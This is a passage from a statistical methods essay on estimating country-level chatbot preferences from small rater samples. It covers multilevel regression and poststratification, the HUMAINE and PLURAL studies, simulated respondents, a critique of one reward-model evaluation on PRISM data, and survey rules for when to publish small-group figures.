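4. Predict the share preferring A in every cell of the table, including cells without raters.
5. Average the predictions, using the census shares as weights.
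6. Compute an interval. The software produces thousands of plausible sets of values for the model's parameters, called posterior draws. The analyst repeats steps 4 and 5 for each draw and takes the middle 95% of the results.
7. Check the model. One check is to simulate ratings from it and see whether they resemble the real ones.

Suppose a country's 15 raters include no one aged 45 or older without a degree. In the fitted model, the general level and the country effect add up to 0.1. Being under 45 adds 0.4 and being older subtracts 0.4. Having a degree adds 0.2 and not having one subtracts 0.2.

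| Group | Raters | Share of adults | Log-odds | Predicted to prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, degree | 8 | 18% | 0.7 | 67% |
| Under 45, no degree | 5 | 32% | 0.3 | 57% |
| 45 or over, degree | 2 | 12% | −0.1 | 48% |
| 45 or over, no degree | 0 | 38% | −0.5 | 38% |

The predictions average 61% when weighted by the raters' own mix of groups and about 50% when weighted by the census shares. Simple poststratification would have had to merge the last group with another, but the model predicts that group's preference from how older people and people without degrees answered in other countries.

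That prediction is right only if age and education have the same effects in this country as elsewhere. An analyst can let the age effect vary between countries and pool those effects too. But two older raters provide almost no information about a country's own age gap, so the model still relies on the average gap across countries.

A country with many raters allows a more demanding check. An analyst can keep a random 15 of PRISM's American raters, refit the model, and compare the new estimate with the one from the full American sample. *Getting the Most Out of Surveys*, a textbook chapter, teaches MRP this way. It draws a small sample from a large American survey, estimates each state's opinion on police reform from that sample alone, and measures the errors.

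### Where pooling misleads

When an unusual country has few raters, pooling can make both its estimate and its interval misleading. In the example with 15 raters, the pooled 95% interval runs from 48% to 66%. If the country's true share is 70%, intervals computed this way will contain it in only about 2% of samples. The 95% rate is an average over countries whose true values follow the model's bell curve, and only about one country in 370 on that curve would be as unusual as this one. Analysts can replace the bell curve with a distribution that allows more extreme values, which pulls the estimates for unusual countries less strongly toward the average. That helps when the country has plenty of data, but 15 raters are too few to distinguish an unusual country from an ordinary one with an unlucky sample.

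Country predictors improve the estimates on average, but they can also determine them almost completely. Suppose region and income predict a share of 62% for the same country, and true values typically lie 3 points from such predictions. Because τ is now 3 points, the raters' answers have a weight of only 6%, and the estimate is 62.5%. Another country with the same region and income would get nearly the same estimate, whatever its 15 raters answered. A map of these estimates would mostly show region and income, and an analyst who used it to show that richer countries prefer A would be repeating an assumption built into the model.

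With few countries, τ is uncertain. If nine countries have 50 raters each, each country's standard error is about 7 points. If the true τ is 5, subtracting the noise from the observed spread gives an estimated τ of zero in more than a quarter of studies, and every country then receives the same estimate. In about one study in 20, the estimated τ is roughly 10 or more, and the model puts about two-thirds or more of the weight on each country's own data instead of one-third. A Bayesian model reduces this danger, but it needs a prior for τ. With nine countries the choice of prior affects the results, so the model is worth refitting with a different one.

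The census table may also be missing, since a country may publish totals for age and for education but not for their combinations. Detailed counts of fluent English speakers or chatbot users are even harder to find. The analyst can then test how much the unknown shares affect the estimate. In the worked example, moving 10% of adults from the first group in the table to the last lowers the national estimate by about 3 points.

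Pooling corrects only for sampling noise. The formula gives a large sample nearly full weight even if the sample is biased, and if raters in every country share a bias, the general mean has it too.

### Tests against known answers

Elections are a good test of MRP because the true result becomes known. *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls* applies MRP to daily polls on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, by one of the researchers, reports that the polls collected over 750,000 responses in 45 days, but only 7% came from women. After MRP, the estimates were in line with those of leading forecasters, who had combined hundreds of traditional polls.

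But 7% of 750,000 is still more than 50,000 responses, so the model had plenty of evidence about how women would vote. That sample was lopsided but large, whereas a country with 15 raters has too few people in every group. An evaluation that Gelman discusses in *Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) vs. survey sample weighting* has the same limitation. It found MRP generally more accurate and precise than conventional weights, but it used large health surveys.

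Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested MRP on samples closer in size to preference datasets. They estimated opinion in US states from national surveys of about 1,500 people, an average of 30 per state. PRISM also has 1,500 participants, spread over 74 countries of birth. In a summary on Gelman's blog, Buttice and Highton call MRP's performance highly variable and say that a researcher with one survey and no true values to compare against will find it difficult to judge how good the estimates are.

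The paper prompted a debate among MRP's users. Lax, Phillips and Ghitza responded to its recommendations in *Mister P* (2013) and noted that it had checked more estimates than earlier work. Esarey, in *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification* (2013), recommends the paper but points out that MRP is more accurate than raw state averages, especially when states have few respondents. These views are compatible because reducing a typical error from 12 points to 4.6 is a large improvement, but the estimates are still a poor guide to which countries differ if true values vary by only 5 points.

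Countries are probably harder to pool than American states, which share a language, two main parties and a census. Toshkov (2015) tested MRP across countries with data from Eurobarometer, a regular survey of public opinion in Europe. According to a summary by PoliSciData, MRP reliably recovered countries' average attitudes, but its exact rankings and its estimates for extreme countries should be treated with caution. Samples in which large countries supplied more respondents did no worse than samples with equal numbers from each country. Most of the adjustment came from modeling the country means rather than from the census weighting. For preference data, this suggests putting more effort into choosing country predictors than into building a very detailed census table.

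### HUMAINE

The largest public application of these ideas to chatbots is HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues' study of 28 models, which also provided the previous section's evidence about age. Each of the 23,404 participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities such as communication style.

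The researchers recruited from 22 overlapping groups. The United States and the United Kingdom each had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and there were three political groups in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

The analysis uses the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. The advantage of model A over model B for a particular rater is

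η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustment for A − adjustment for B) / √3

A model's adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age, ethnic and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of the three outcomes are

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν, so that the chances add up to 1. The value of ν sets how common ties are. About 10% of overall verdicts were ties, which corresponds to a ν of about 0.22 for evenly matched models. If A's advantage is 0.3, A then wins 58% of the time, B wins 32%, and 10% are ties. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of verdicts were ties. The same advantage would give A only 23% of wins and B 13%.

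The multilevel model partially pools the group adjustments. Each adjustment is a draw from a standard normal distribution, centered so that the groups on an axis average zero, and multiplied by a scale τ that is estimated separately for age, ethnicity and politics. Each τ has an exponential prior with a mean of 1/12 (about 0.08), which puts 95% of the probability below 0.25. At the prior mean, belonging to a particular age group would typically change one model's expected result against another by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Thousands of comparisons per group can outweigh this prior if the real differences are larger. A team that used the same prior for countries with 15 raters each might find hardly any differences between countries, largely because the prior favors small ones.

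The last step adjusts each model's skill to the population:

population skill = skill + (average age adjustment + average ethnic adjustment + average political adjustment) / √3

Each average uses the groups' population shares. Because the three effects are added together, the calculation needs only separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics, as raking does. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party preference, so the political shares must come from another source.

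For each posterior draw, the researchers then computed how many points each model would earn against the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of the draws, but many lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

Ordinary MRP predicts a result for each group and then averages the results, whereas HUMAINE averages the skills across groups first and then predicts a result. The two methods can give different answers because the formula that converts skills into chances of winning is nonlinear. Suppose A's advantage is 1 among half the population and −0.2 among the other half, and there are no ties. A wins 88% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second, or 64% overall, but the average advantage of 0.4 gives 69%. If the real groups differ much less than this, as is likely under the prior, the discrepancy will be small.

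The model has no interactions, so being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. Interactions accounted for 7% of the variation between combinations of age and politics in the United States, and for 50% between combinations of politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom. The largest departure from adding the separate effects was 8.5 percentage points. But some British combinations had few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. With 26 observations, a tie rate of 10% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so much of the British variation could be noise. Tie rates also measure only how often people choose a winner, not which model they choose, so the check can't establish whether the effects on preferences for particular models add up.

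The researchers left out interactions to keep the model simple and avoid fitting noise, since combinations of all three characteristics had a median of only 105 observations. For future work, they suggest a multilevel model that includes the interactions and pools them strongly towards zero.

A more basic omission is that the hierarchical model does not account for repeat participation. People could take part once for every group they belonged to, and again in later rounds. Petrova and colleagues write that the model handles the overlap between groups, and it does, but its equations contain no term for the individual rater. Two comparisons by one person therefore count as if they came from two people with the same demographics.

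Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, updated with data through June 2026, reports that 9,681 of 23,707 people had made at least two comparisons, with an average of about two clear verdicts per person. If the intraclass correlation were 0.2, the design effect would be at least 1.2, so the standard errors would be at least 10% too small. The correlation may be lower for the choice of winner, because information about individual raters barely helped Prolific predict which model they would pick. It did help predict whether they would call a tie, so the standard errors for tie rates are probably further off.

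HUMAINE pools demographic groups rather than countries. It covers only the United States and the United Kingdom, and two countries provide almost no information for estimating between-country variance. Petrova and colleagues attribute this limit to their budget and the availability of census data. According to Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*, the participant pool has since expanded to Asia-Pacific, the Middle East, North Africa and Chinese expatriate communities.

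All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants and sells access to them. They mainly argue that AI evaluation needs carefully recruited raters, and Prolific uses the same argument to sell its service. The researchers released the ratings, so others can refit the model with a rater effect or with interactions.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the data to study a different problem, uncertain population shares. They let the shares of ethnic groups shift by up to a chosen amount and looked for the mix of models with the highest worst-case win rate. Allowing larger shifts raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The same approach could help where a country has no reliable census table, but it still needs enough raters to estimate each group's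 preferences.

Prolific's update also shows why demographic adjustment within a country may change little. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained about 1% of the variation in individual judgments. Even a small average difference between countries can reorder closely matched models, though, and some models ranked three or four places higher in one of the two countries than in the other. Detecting such a difference took thousands of people in each country, and a pooled multilevel model with 15 raters would mostly remove it.

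### Simulated answers for missing raters

A language model can produce any number of answers for a country with few raters. In *silicon sampling*, researchers give the model a description of a person, such as a 60-year-old woman in Kenya, and ask how that person would answer.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for raters from the four quadrants of the cultural map. They trained two small models on human ratings from three safety datasets and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. For each item, the models had to predict whether a majority in each quadrant would find it unsafe. They did better than a rule that calls everything unsafe on two datasets, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one with raters from all four quadrants. Some of the errors may come from the majority labels themselves, because a quadrant's "majority" could be based on three raters.

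The trained models were slightly more useful for choosing which items to send to human raters. When half the items were culturally sensitive and half were safe according to every quadrant, the better model had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every item. F1 combines the share of sensitive items a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared simulated answers with those from the European Social Survey, which uses random samples. The test covered 42 questions and 685 respondents in each of 30 countries. When each simulated person was described only by gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal details did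 not consistently improve it.

Within countries, the simulations barely predicted individual answers. The correlation between a person's real and simulated answers was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary regression on five demographic variables. The simulated answers also varied only about 60% as much as the real ones. In effect, the model produced one rough estimate for each country and added random variation around it.

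The question format could even reverse the order of countries. With only a numerical scale, the model's country averages on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish correlated at −0.82 with the real averages. Low numbers meant agreement on that question, but the model seems to have treated them as disagreement. Labeling the ends of the scale in words largely removed such reversals.

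Wang got better estimates without a language model by averaging the survey results of each country's neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, this average was off by 0.056 for the median question, compared with 0.180 for the simulated answers, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Wang used two small models from 2024, so current models may do better. But any new model should beat the neighbors' average before it is used to replace missing raters.

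Simulated answers also make the uncertainty look much too small. A thousand simulated Kenyans would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, but they would all reflect the same expectation about Kenya. It is safer to enter the simulated average as one more country predictor in a multilevel model, which can estimate from well-sampled countries how much weight to give it. If τ is 5 points, a predictor with a correlation of 0.52 would lower it to about 4.3. In Wang's study, predictions from region and national income had a correlation of 0.62, which would lower τ to 3.9.

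Tying each simulation to a real person may work better. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) had GPT-4o read the posts of 1,054 users of the social network X and infer their characteristics and voting intentions, then applied MRP to the results. The final poll before the 2024 US presidential election was right about the winner in 50 of 51 contests. However, the prompts included the 2020 results for the user's state, and repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45. Estimates of chatbot preferences have no past election to start from, and few people post about which of two answers they prefer.

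Another approach keeps the human raters and uses the language model to make their ratings go further. The model rates every item, people rate a random subset, and the corrected estimate is

average of all the model's ratings + average of (human rating − model's rating) on the subset

If the model rates 1,000 comments at 2.4 on average, and people's ratings are on average 0.5 lower than the model's on the comments they judge, the corrected average is 1.9. This correction removes the model's average error if the raters are a random sample of the group.

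Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, applied this correction separately to different age groups, using POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. Intervals based only on GPT-5.2's ratings contained the groups' average ratings between 12% and 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. Coverage was 13% when they asked the model to adopt a rater's demographic profile. The corrected intervals contained the averages 95% of the time.

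They also tried allocating more human ratings to the groups the model predicted worst. The group aged 50 or over received about 26 ratings instead of 22, and its error fell from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the average error across the age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points, because the other groups received fewer ratings. A study with a fixed budget would face the same trade-off between countries.

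The benefit depends on how well the model predicts individual ratings. If its predictions correlate with the human ratings at r, the best version of the correction makes n human ratings as informative as about n / (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 would make 15 ratings as informative as 20, but Wang found a correlation of only 0.03 within countries, which adds almost nothing.

Even that calculation assumes independent ratings. Language models can often predict which comments will offend most people, which reduces the noise from the choice of comments. They are much worse at predicting which raters are severe, so the variance between raters remains. Mehrotra and colleagues did not test for this problem, because they checked their intervals against the average of the 1,000 ratings in their dataset, not against a wider population. For a country with 15 raters, the correction can make up for having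 few rated items but not for having few raters, and it cannot be calculated for a country with none.

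## Testing a reward model on one country's few raters

Developers also train a reward model for a country on the choices of some of its raters and test it on the choices of the others. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the answer the rater preferred. Random guessing scores 50%.

When a country has few raters, a reward model trained on them learns their personal tastes along with whatever is typical of the country. Its measured accuracy also depends on which few people are in the test.

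### Keeping each rater on one side of the split

PRISM's raters wrote about 19 messages each and usually scored two to four answers to every message. Four scored answers make six pairs. If an analyst splits the pairs at random, the training set may include a rater's preference for A over B and for B over C, while the test set includes the pair A and C. The model can get that pair right just by learning how the rater ranked those answers.

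All of a rater's data has to go on the same side of the train-test split, because a claim about Mexicans in general needs a test on Mexicans whose ratings were not used in training. Splitting by conversation doesn't ensure this. A rater who likes short answers likes them in every conversation, so a model trained on three of that rater's conversations has an advantage when tested on the other three.

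Other questions need other splits. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that fill in missing ratings for known people, so it deliberately included some of every rater's ratings in the training data. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM raters back after two years to judge models trained on their earlier ratings. That is the right test of a personalized model, because its users would be the people whose ratings it was trained on.

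Across 46 datasets and 15 algorithms, Lowmanstone and colleagues also found that predictions were generally better for raters who tended to agree with others. A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall just because a small test group includes two or three people with unusual tastes. Collecting more pairs from the same group would not remove this effect.

### Seven countries and a global reward model

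Oh and colleagues split PRISM by rater. In each of their seven countries, they assigned 85% of the raters to training and 15% to the test. They started from a "global" reward model, trained on general preference data, and trained it further on each country's pairs. Their baseline treats all of these pairs equally. Their own method, called SCPO, uses the global model's rewards to select and weight the pairs:

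- **Filtering** keeps a pair only if the global model gives the rater's choice a probability below a threshold, τ. This removes preferences that the global model already predicts well.
- **Weighting** multiplies a pair's influence on training by e^((reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer) / β), up to a maximum of 1. The rewards are the global model's, and β sets how sharply the weight falls as the disagreement grows.

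For example, a South African rater asked how many countries use the death penalty and scored one answer 85 and another 30. The global model gave these answers rewards of −0.06 and 1.02, so it gave the rater's choice a 25% probability. With τ at 0.5, the filter keeps this pair. With β at 1, the pair's weight is e^−1.08, or 0.34. The reason for the weighting is a suspicion that very strong disagreements with the global model are often errors or outliers rather than cultural differences.

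The table shows the accuracy of the smaller of the two reward models they tested, which came from the OpenAssistant project.

| | Mexico | Average of seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Baseline | 60.9% ± 1.5 | 62.1% |
| SCPO, default settings | 67.7% ± 1.8 | 62.7% |

The gain of almost seven points in Mexico is by far the largest that SCPO's default settings achieved over the baseline in any country.

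### How many people are behind the Mexican figure

The published percentages show how large the Mexican test set was. When Oh and colleagues list results for different settings, every Mexican accuracy is a multiple of 1/122. The global model's 51.64%, for instance, is 63 of 122. The test therefore seems to contain 122 pairs. (The headline figure fits slightly less well. Three runs on 122 pairs can average 67.49% or 67.76%, but not the reported 67.65%.)

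The number of Mexican test raters is also inferred. PRISM has 69 raters born in Mexico, and 15% of 69 is about ten. By the same reasoning, the other six countries had 281 to 462 test pairs each, or roughly 20 to 50 per test rater, while Mexico had only 12. The Mexican test raters may have supplied unusually few usable pairs, or there may have been fewer than ten of them. The code that made the split would settle the question.

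If all 122 pairs were independent, an accuracy of 60.9% would have a 95% interval of about ±9 points. But the pairs are clustered by rater. With ten raters and an assumed intraclass correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.1. Applying it and using the t value for ten people widens the interval to about ±14.5 points.

Some of the pairs are also close to ties. One Chilean rater scored two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, which Oh and colleagues treat as a preference for the first. A one-point difference is well within the noise of PRISM's slider, so such pairs pull every model's accuracy towards 50%.

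### Training runs and raters

The ± values in the table are much smaller than these intervals because they measure only how much accuracy varies between training runs. Oh and colleagues trained each model three times, shuffling the training data differently each time. An earlier anonymous draft of the paper, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, states that the error bars come from these runs. Every run used the same training raters and the same ten or so test raters.

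Variation between training runs matters to a developer who wants to know whether a second run would give a similar model. But averaging 100 runs would nearly eliminate it, even with no additional Mexican raters. In the example with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, including this variation as well as that between test raters would widen the interval by less than half a point.

Neither the ± values nor an interval based on the test raters accounts for the choice of training raters. About 59 Mexicans supplied the training data, and a different 59 would have produced a different model. An interval based only on the test raters therefore applies to the model that was trained, not to the method in general.

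*Cross-validation by rater* covers more of this variation and makes better use of a small sample:

1. Divide the 69 Mexican raters into seven groups of about ten.
2. Train seven models, leaving out a different group each time.
3. Test each model on the group it did not see.
4. Combine the results, so that each rater has been in the test once.

This method increases the test sample from about ten people to 69, which reduces sampling error by a factor of about 2.6, but it takes seven times as much training. The seven models' results are not fully independent, because any two models share most of their training raters, so an ordinary confidence interval will be somewhat too narrow.

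### Comparing two models on the same raters

The claim that SCPO works better than the baseline in Mexico rests on a 6.7-point gain in accuracy, or about eight of 122 pairs. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 122 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±12 points. But they were tested on the same pairs, which can make the comparison more precise. A pair that both models get right or both get wrong doesn't change the difference between their accuracies, so only the pairs on which they disagree add noise.

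Oh and colleagues also report accuracy on only the pairs where the rater disagreed with the global model, which in Mexico means 59 of the 122. SCPO got about 12 more of these right than the baseline did, but about four fewer of the remaining 63. SCPO and the baseline must therefore have disagreed on at least about 16 pairs. The table shows how the interval depends on the actual number, treating the pairs as independent.

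| Pairs on which the models disagree | Only SCPO right | Only baseline right | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 to 13 points |
| 30 | 19 | 11 | −2 to 15 points |
| 60 | 34 | 26 | −6 to 19 points |

Pairing narrows the interval a great deal if the models' choices rarely differ, but not at all if they differ on half the pairs. Even in the most favorable case, the lower end of the interval is only just above zero.

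These intervals still don't account for clustering. To include it, an analyst applies the cluster bootstrap to the difference, computing both models' accuracies on each new sample of raters and subtracting one from the other. Both models must use the same sample, because separate draws would undo the pairing. If each model was trained several times, the analyst can first average its results on each pair over the runs.

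Suppose ten raters supplied 12 pairs each, and the models disagreed on 16 of the 120 pairs. For each rater, the analyst counts how many more pairs SCPO got right than the baseline did. The counts are +5, +4, +2, +1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −2. They add up to 8 of the 120 pairs, a gain of 6.7 percentage points. The bootstrap interval runs from about −4 to 18 points. A t interval on the ten counts, which is safer with so few raters, runs from about −7 to 20 points. Without the rater at +5, the gain would be 2.8 points.

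These counts are invented, and the real ones may vary less. If they do vary this much, a study would need about 62 test raters for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size. PRISM has 69 Mexicans in total, so only cross-validation could provide that many.

### Settings chosen after seeing the test

Oh and colleagues report that SCPO outperforms the baseline in six of the seven countries. That count includes every country where at least one of three versions of SCPO did better. Weighting without filtering beat the baseline in two countries, while filtering and weighting together beat it in three with default settings and five with tuned settings.

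Picking the best of several versions in each country makes a method look better than it is. If the three versions of SCPO and the baseline were all equally good, at least one version would beat the baseline by luck in about three quarters of countries, or about five out of seven. Winning in six out of seven is therefore weak evidence that SCPO is better. A fair comparison would choose one version before the test and use it for every country.

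The results for different filter thresholds show how unstable the Mexican figure is. A lower threshold keeps fewer training pairs.

| Threshold τ | Training pairs kept | Accuracy in Mexico | Average of seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 54.9% | 45.6% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 55.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 64.8% | 54.7% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 59.8% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 63.1% | 61.0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
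| 0.7 | 58% | 64.8% | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Average accuracy rises steadily to a peak at a threshold of 0.7 and then declines, while Mexico's accuracy fluctuates. When the threshold moves from 0.7 to 0.8, the model gets eight fewer of Mexico's 122 pairs right, a drop as large as the whole headline gain. There is no obvious cultural reason for Mexican preferences to respond so sharply to such a small change.

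Results differ between experiments even when τ and β are the same. With the default settings, τ = 0.5 and β = 1, Mexico's accuracy is 67.7% in the main comparison but 63.1% in the table above, which would cut the gain over the baseline to about two points. With the tuned settings, τ = 0.7 and β = 1.1, accuracy is lower in the main comparison, at 63.4%, than in the corresponding test of β, at 67.2%. Other training choices, such as the learning rate, may have differed between these experiments.

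Oh and colleagues also seem to have used the test raters to tune τ and β. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set for choosing settings. They scored different values of τ and β on the PRISM test preferences, and their tuned settings are the values with the highest seven-country averages. The test results are therefore not an independent check of those settings.

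The resulting bias is probably small for the average, because neighboring settings score almost the same. Picking the best threshold for Mexico alone would produce a much larger bias. The highest of the nine Mexican accuracies is 68.9%, but their mean, which includes low thresholds that hurt most countries, is 60.9%, the same as the baseline's accuracy. Choosing the settings by cross-validation among the training raters, and using the test raters only once at the end, avoids this bias.

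### What the seven-country average supports

The average over all seven countries uses about 2,265 test pairs and, by the same inference as before, roughly 65 raters. Each country has its own test raters, so sampling noise is independent across countries and much of it cancels in the average. The noise also adds to the variation in gains between countries, so an analyst can compute a t interval for the average gain from the seven published differences.

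| Comparison | Average gain | 95% interval | Countries with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline over global model | 3.6 points | 0.0 to 7.1 | 6 |
| SCPO with default settings over baseline | 0.6 points | −2.1 to 3.3 | 3 |
| SCPO with tuned settings over baseline | 1.3 points | 0.1 to 2.5 | 5 |
| Filtering by the global model over random filtering | 3.5 points | 0.5 to 6.4 | 6 |

The average gives fairly good evidence that training on a country's PRISM raters improves on the global model. It also suggests that using the global model to choose which training pairs to discard works better than discarding pairs at random. The evidence that SCPO beats ordinary training on all the pairs is weaker. The default version does better on average only because of Mexico, and without Mexico it scores 0.4 points lower than ordinary training. The tuned version's gain is more consistent, but its settings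 were chosen using the same raters it was tested on.

With a second reward model, the larger and more recent Tülu 3, SCPO's default settings raised Mexico's accuracy by only 0.8 points over the baseline and lowered the seven-country average by 1.5 points. If Mexican raters had distinctive tastes that SCPO was especially good at capturing, we might expect similar gains with both models. However, Oh and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted the small filtered dataset.

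The average cannot show that the reward models learned anything specific to a country. PRISM's raters in every country scored short answers from the same 21 language models, so training on one country's raters may help to predict the scores of another's. None of the comparison models was trained on another country's PRISM raters. A simple control would be to train one model on as many Chileans as there were Mexicans in the Mexican model's training data, train another on raters from all seven countries, and test both on Mexicans.

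*PRISM-X* gives reason to expect a pooled model to do well. Its raters preferred models trained on PRISM's ratings to the original model, but adapting a model to each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. Ratings from other people in the same country may add even less than a person's own, although Kirk and colleagues did not test models trained by country.

Some support for SCPO comes from outside PRISM. GlobalOpinionQA pairs international survey questions with the distribution of each country's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between the reward model's scores and those answers rose from about 83 to 92 or 93 in Chile, Mexico and Canada, and fell from 82.1 to 81.8 in Australia. The three gains are large and do not depend on the ten or so Mexican test raters.

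However, Oh and colleagues left out New Zealand and Israel because the baseline had done better there on PRISM. The published comparison also leaves out the baseline, so ordinary training on PRISM might have produced the same gains. Comparing the Mexican model's scores with Chilean answers, and the Chilean model's with Mexican ones, would show whether the improvement is specific to each country.

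### PLURAL's human comparisons

Another approach is to train on survey data and recruit new people for the test. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples in 92 countries. The team chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, for about 500,000 in total. The people behind the training data are therefore more representative than PRISM's volunteers, although the replies are synthetic.

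The researchers trained a separate language model for each of five countries directly on these data, without a reward model. They then recruited 176 people through Prolific to compare these models' answers with those of other models. Each person saw ten dilemmas and chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, without knowing which model had written each answer.

The researchers fit a mixed model to these choices, with an effect for each rater and one for each question. The table shows the estimated probability that a rater chooses the PLURAL model's answer.

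| Country | Against the original model | Against a model trained on human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72% (31 raters) | 62% (37 raters) |
| Japan | 71% (33 raters) | not tested |
| Brazil | 58% (40 raters) | 52% (35 raters) |
| Overall | 66% | 57% |

The Indian and Japanese results were significant, as was the overall preference over the original model. Neither Brazilian result was significant, nor was the overall 57%. Brazil's 40 raters made about 400 comparisons with the original model. If those comparisons had been independent, with no effects for raters or questions, 58% would have been more than three standard errors from an even split, and the paper could have reported a clear gain.

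Brazil's result is inconclusive, and India's significant result does not show that the method works better in India than in Brazil. The percentages also overstate how often people would notice a difference between the models in ordinary use, because Agarwal and colleagues selected the 36 dilemmas on which an automated judge had found the largest gaps.

Asking raters what is typical of their country, instead of what they prefer, makes it less important that they resemble the population. That helps with a sample in which 52 of the 68 Indians were under 30 and 57 of the 75 Brazilians were men. But the answers reflect beliefs about a country's values, which may differ from what its people want from a chatbot.

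For a related task in *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people from five countries to decide whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference. Participants agreed with each other least when the situation was set in their own country. A few raters may therefore be a poor guide even to what others in their country consider normal.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find enough participants there on Prolific, so nobody from either country judged the models' answers. The evidence for those countries comes from an automated test, in which GPT-5 Mini scored the models' answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions. The researchers compared these scores with each country's scores in an earlier survey of middle managers. In all five countries, the trained model's scores were significantly closer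 to the survey's than the original model's were.

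## Whether to report, merge or withhold a country with few raters

PRISM has 15 raters born in Norway. If nine of them preferred model A to model B, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 36% to 80%. A researcher with a result like this can publish it with its interval, publish a pooled estimate, merge Norway with other countries, publish no figure, or recruit more Norwegians.

Publishing Norway's result with its interval lets a later study combine the 15 answers with its own, but people may quote the 60% and leave out the interval. A pooled estimate is more accurate on average. But with so few raters, it mostly reflects other countries' answers, so anyone publishing it should also state how much weight Norway's own raters had.

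### Minimum samples and maximum widths

Survey organizations have long faced the same choice with small groups inside national samples. Pew Research Center generally reports on a group only if its effective sample size is at least 100, which keeps the margin of error to about 10 percentage points. If the effective size is between 50 and 100, Pew occasionally publishes a figure, always with a confidence interval. It publishes nothing if the effective size is below 50 or the group has fewer than 100 actual interviews. Its typical survey of 10,000 Americans includes just over 50 Muslims and just over 50 Hindus, so Pew doesn't report separate figures for either group.

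Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of error, 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2025) includes a group that meets the threshold for reporting. The survey had 211 Asian respondents, with a margin of error of 8.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of 211 would have a margin of 6.7 points, so the effective sample size was about 121.

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) also limits the width of the interval. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the steps:

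1. Withhold the figure if the sample size or the effective sample size is below 30.
2. Otherwise, compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually wider than the Wilson interval because it guarantees at least 95% coverage.
3. Withhold the figure if the interval is 30 or more points wide.
4. Publish it if the interval is at most 5 points wide.
5. For widths in between, publish it only if the width is at most 130% of the figure itself.

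An official reviews special cases, such as a share of 0% or 100%. The last step is for rare conditions. In one example, 2% of Black children had high blood pressure, with an interval from 0.3% to 6.4%. That interval is only about 6 percentage points wide, but that is three times the estimate.

The table applies both organizations' rules to invented countries where each rater makes one choice and all raters have equal weight.

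| Raters | Prefer A | Clopper–Pearson interval | Pew | NCHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 78% to 100% | withhold | withhold |
| 35 | 18 | 34% to 69% | withhold | withhold |
| 35 | 28 | 63% to 92% | withhold | publish |
| 50 | 25 | 36% to 64% | withhold | publish |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | publish | publish |

Under Pew's rule, only two of PRISM's 74 birth countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, would get a figure. Under the NCHS rule, a country whose raters are evenly split needs about 47 of them. Israel has exactly 47, so up to nine countries would qualify, and the other 65 would fail both rules.

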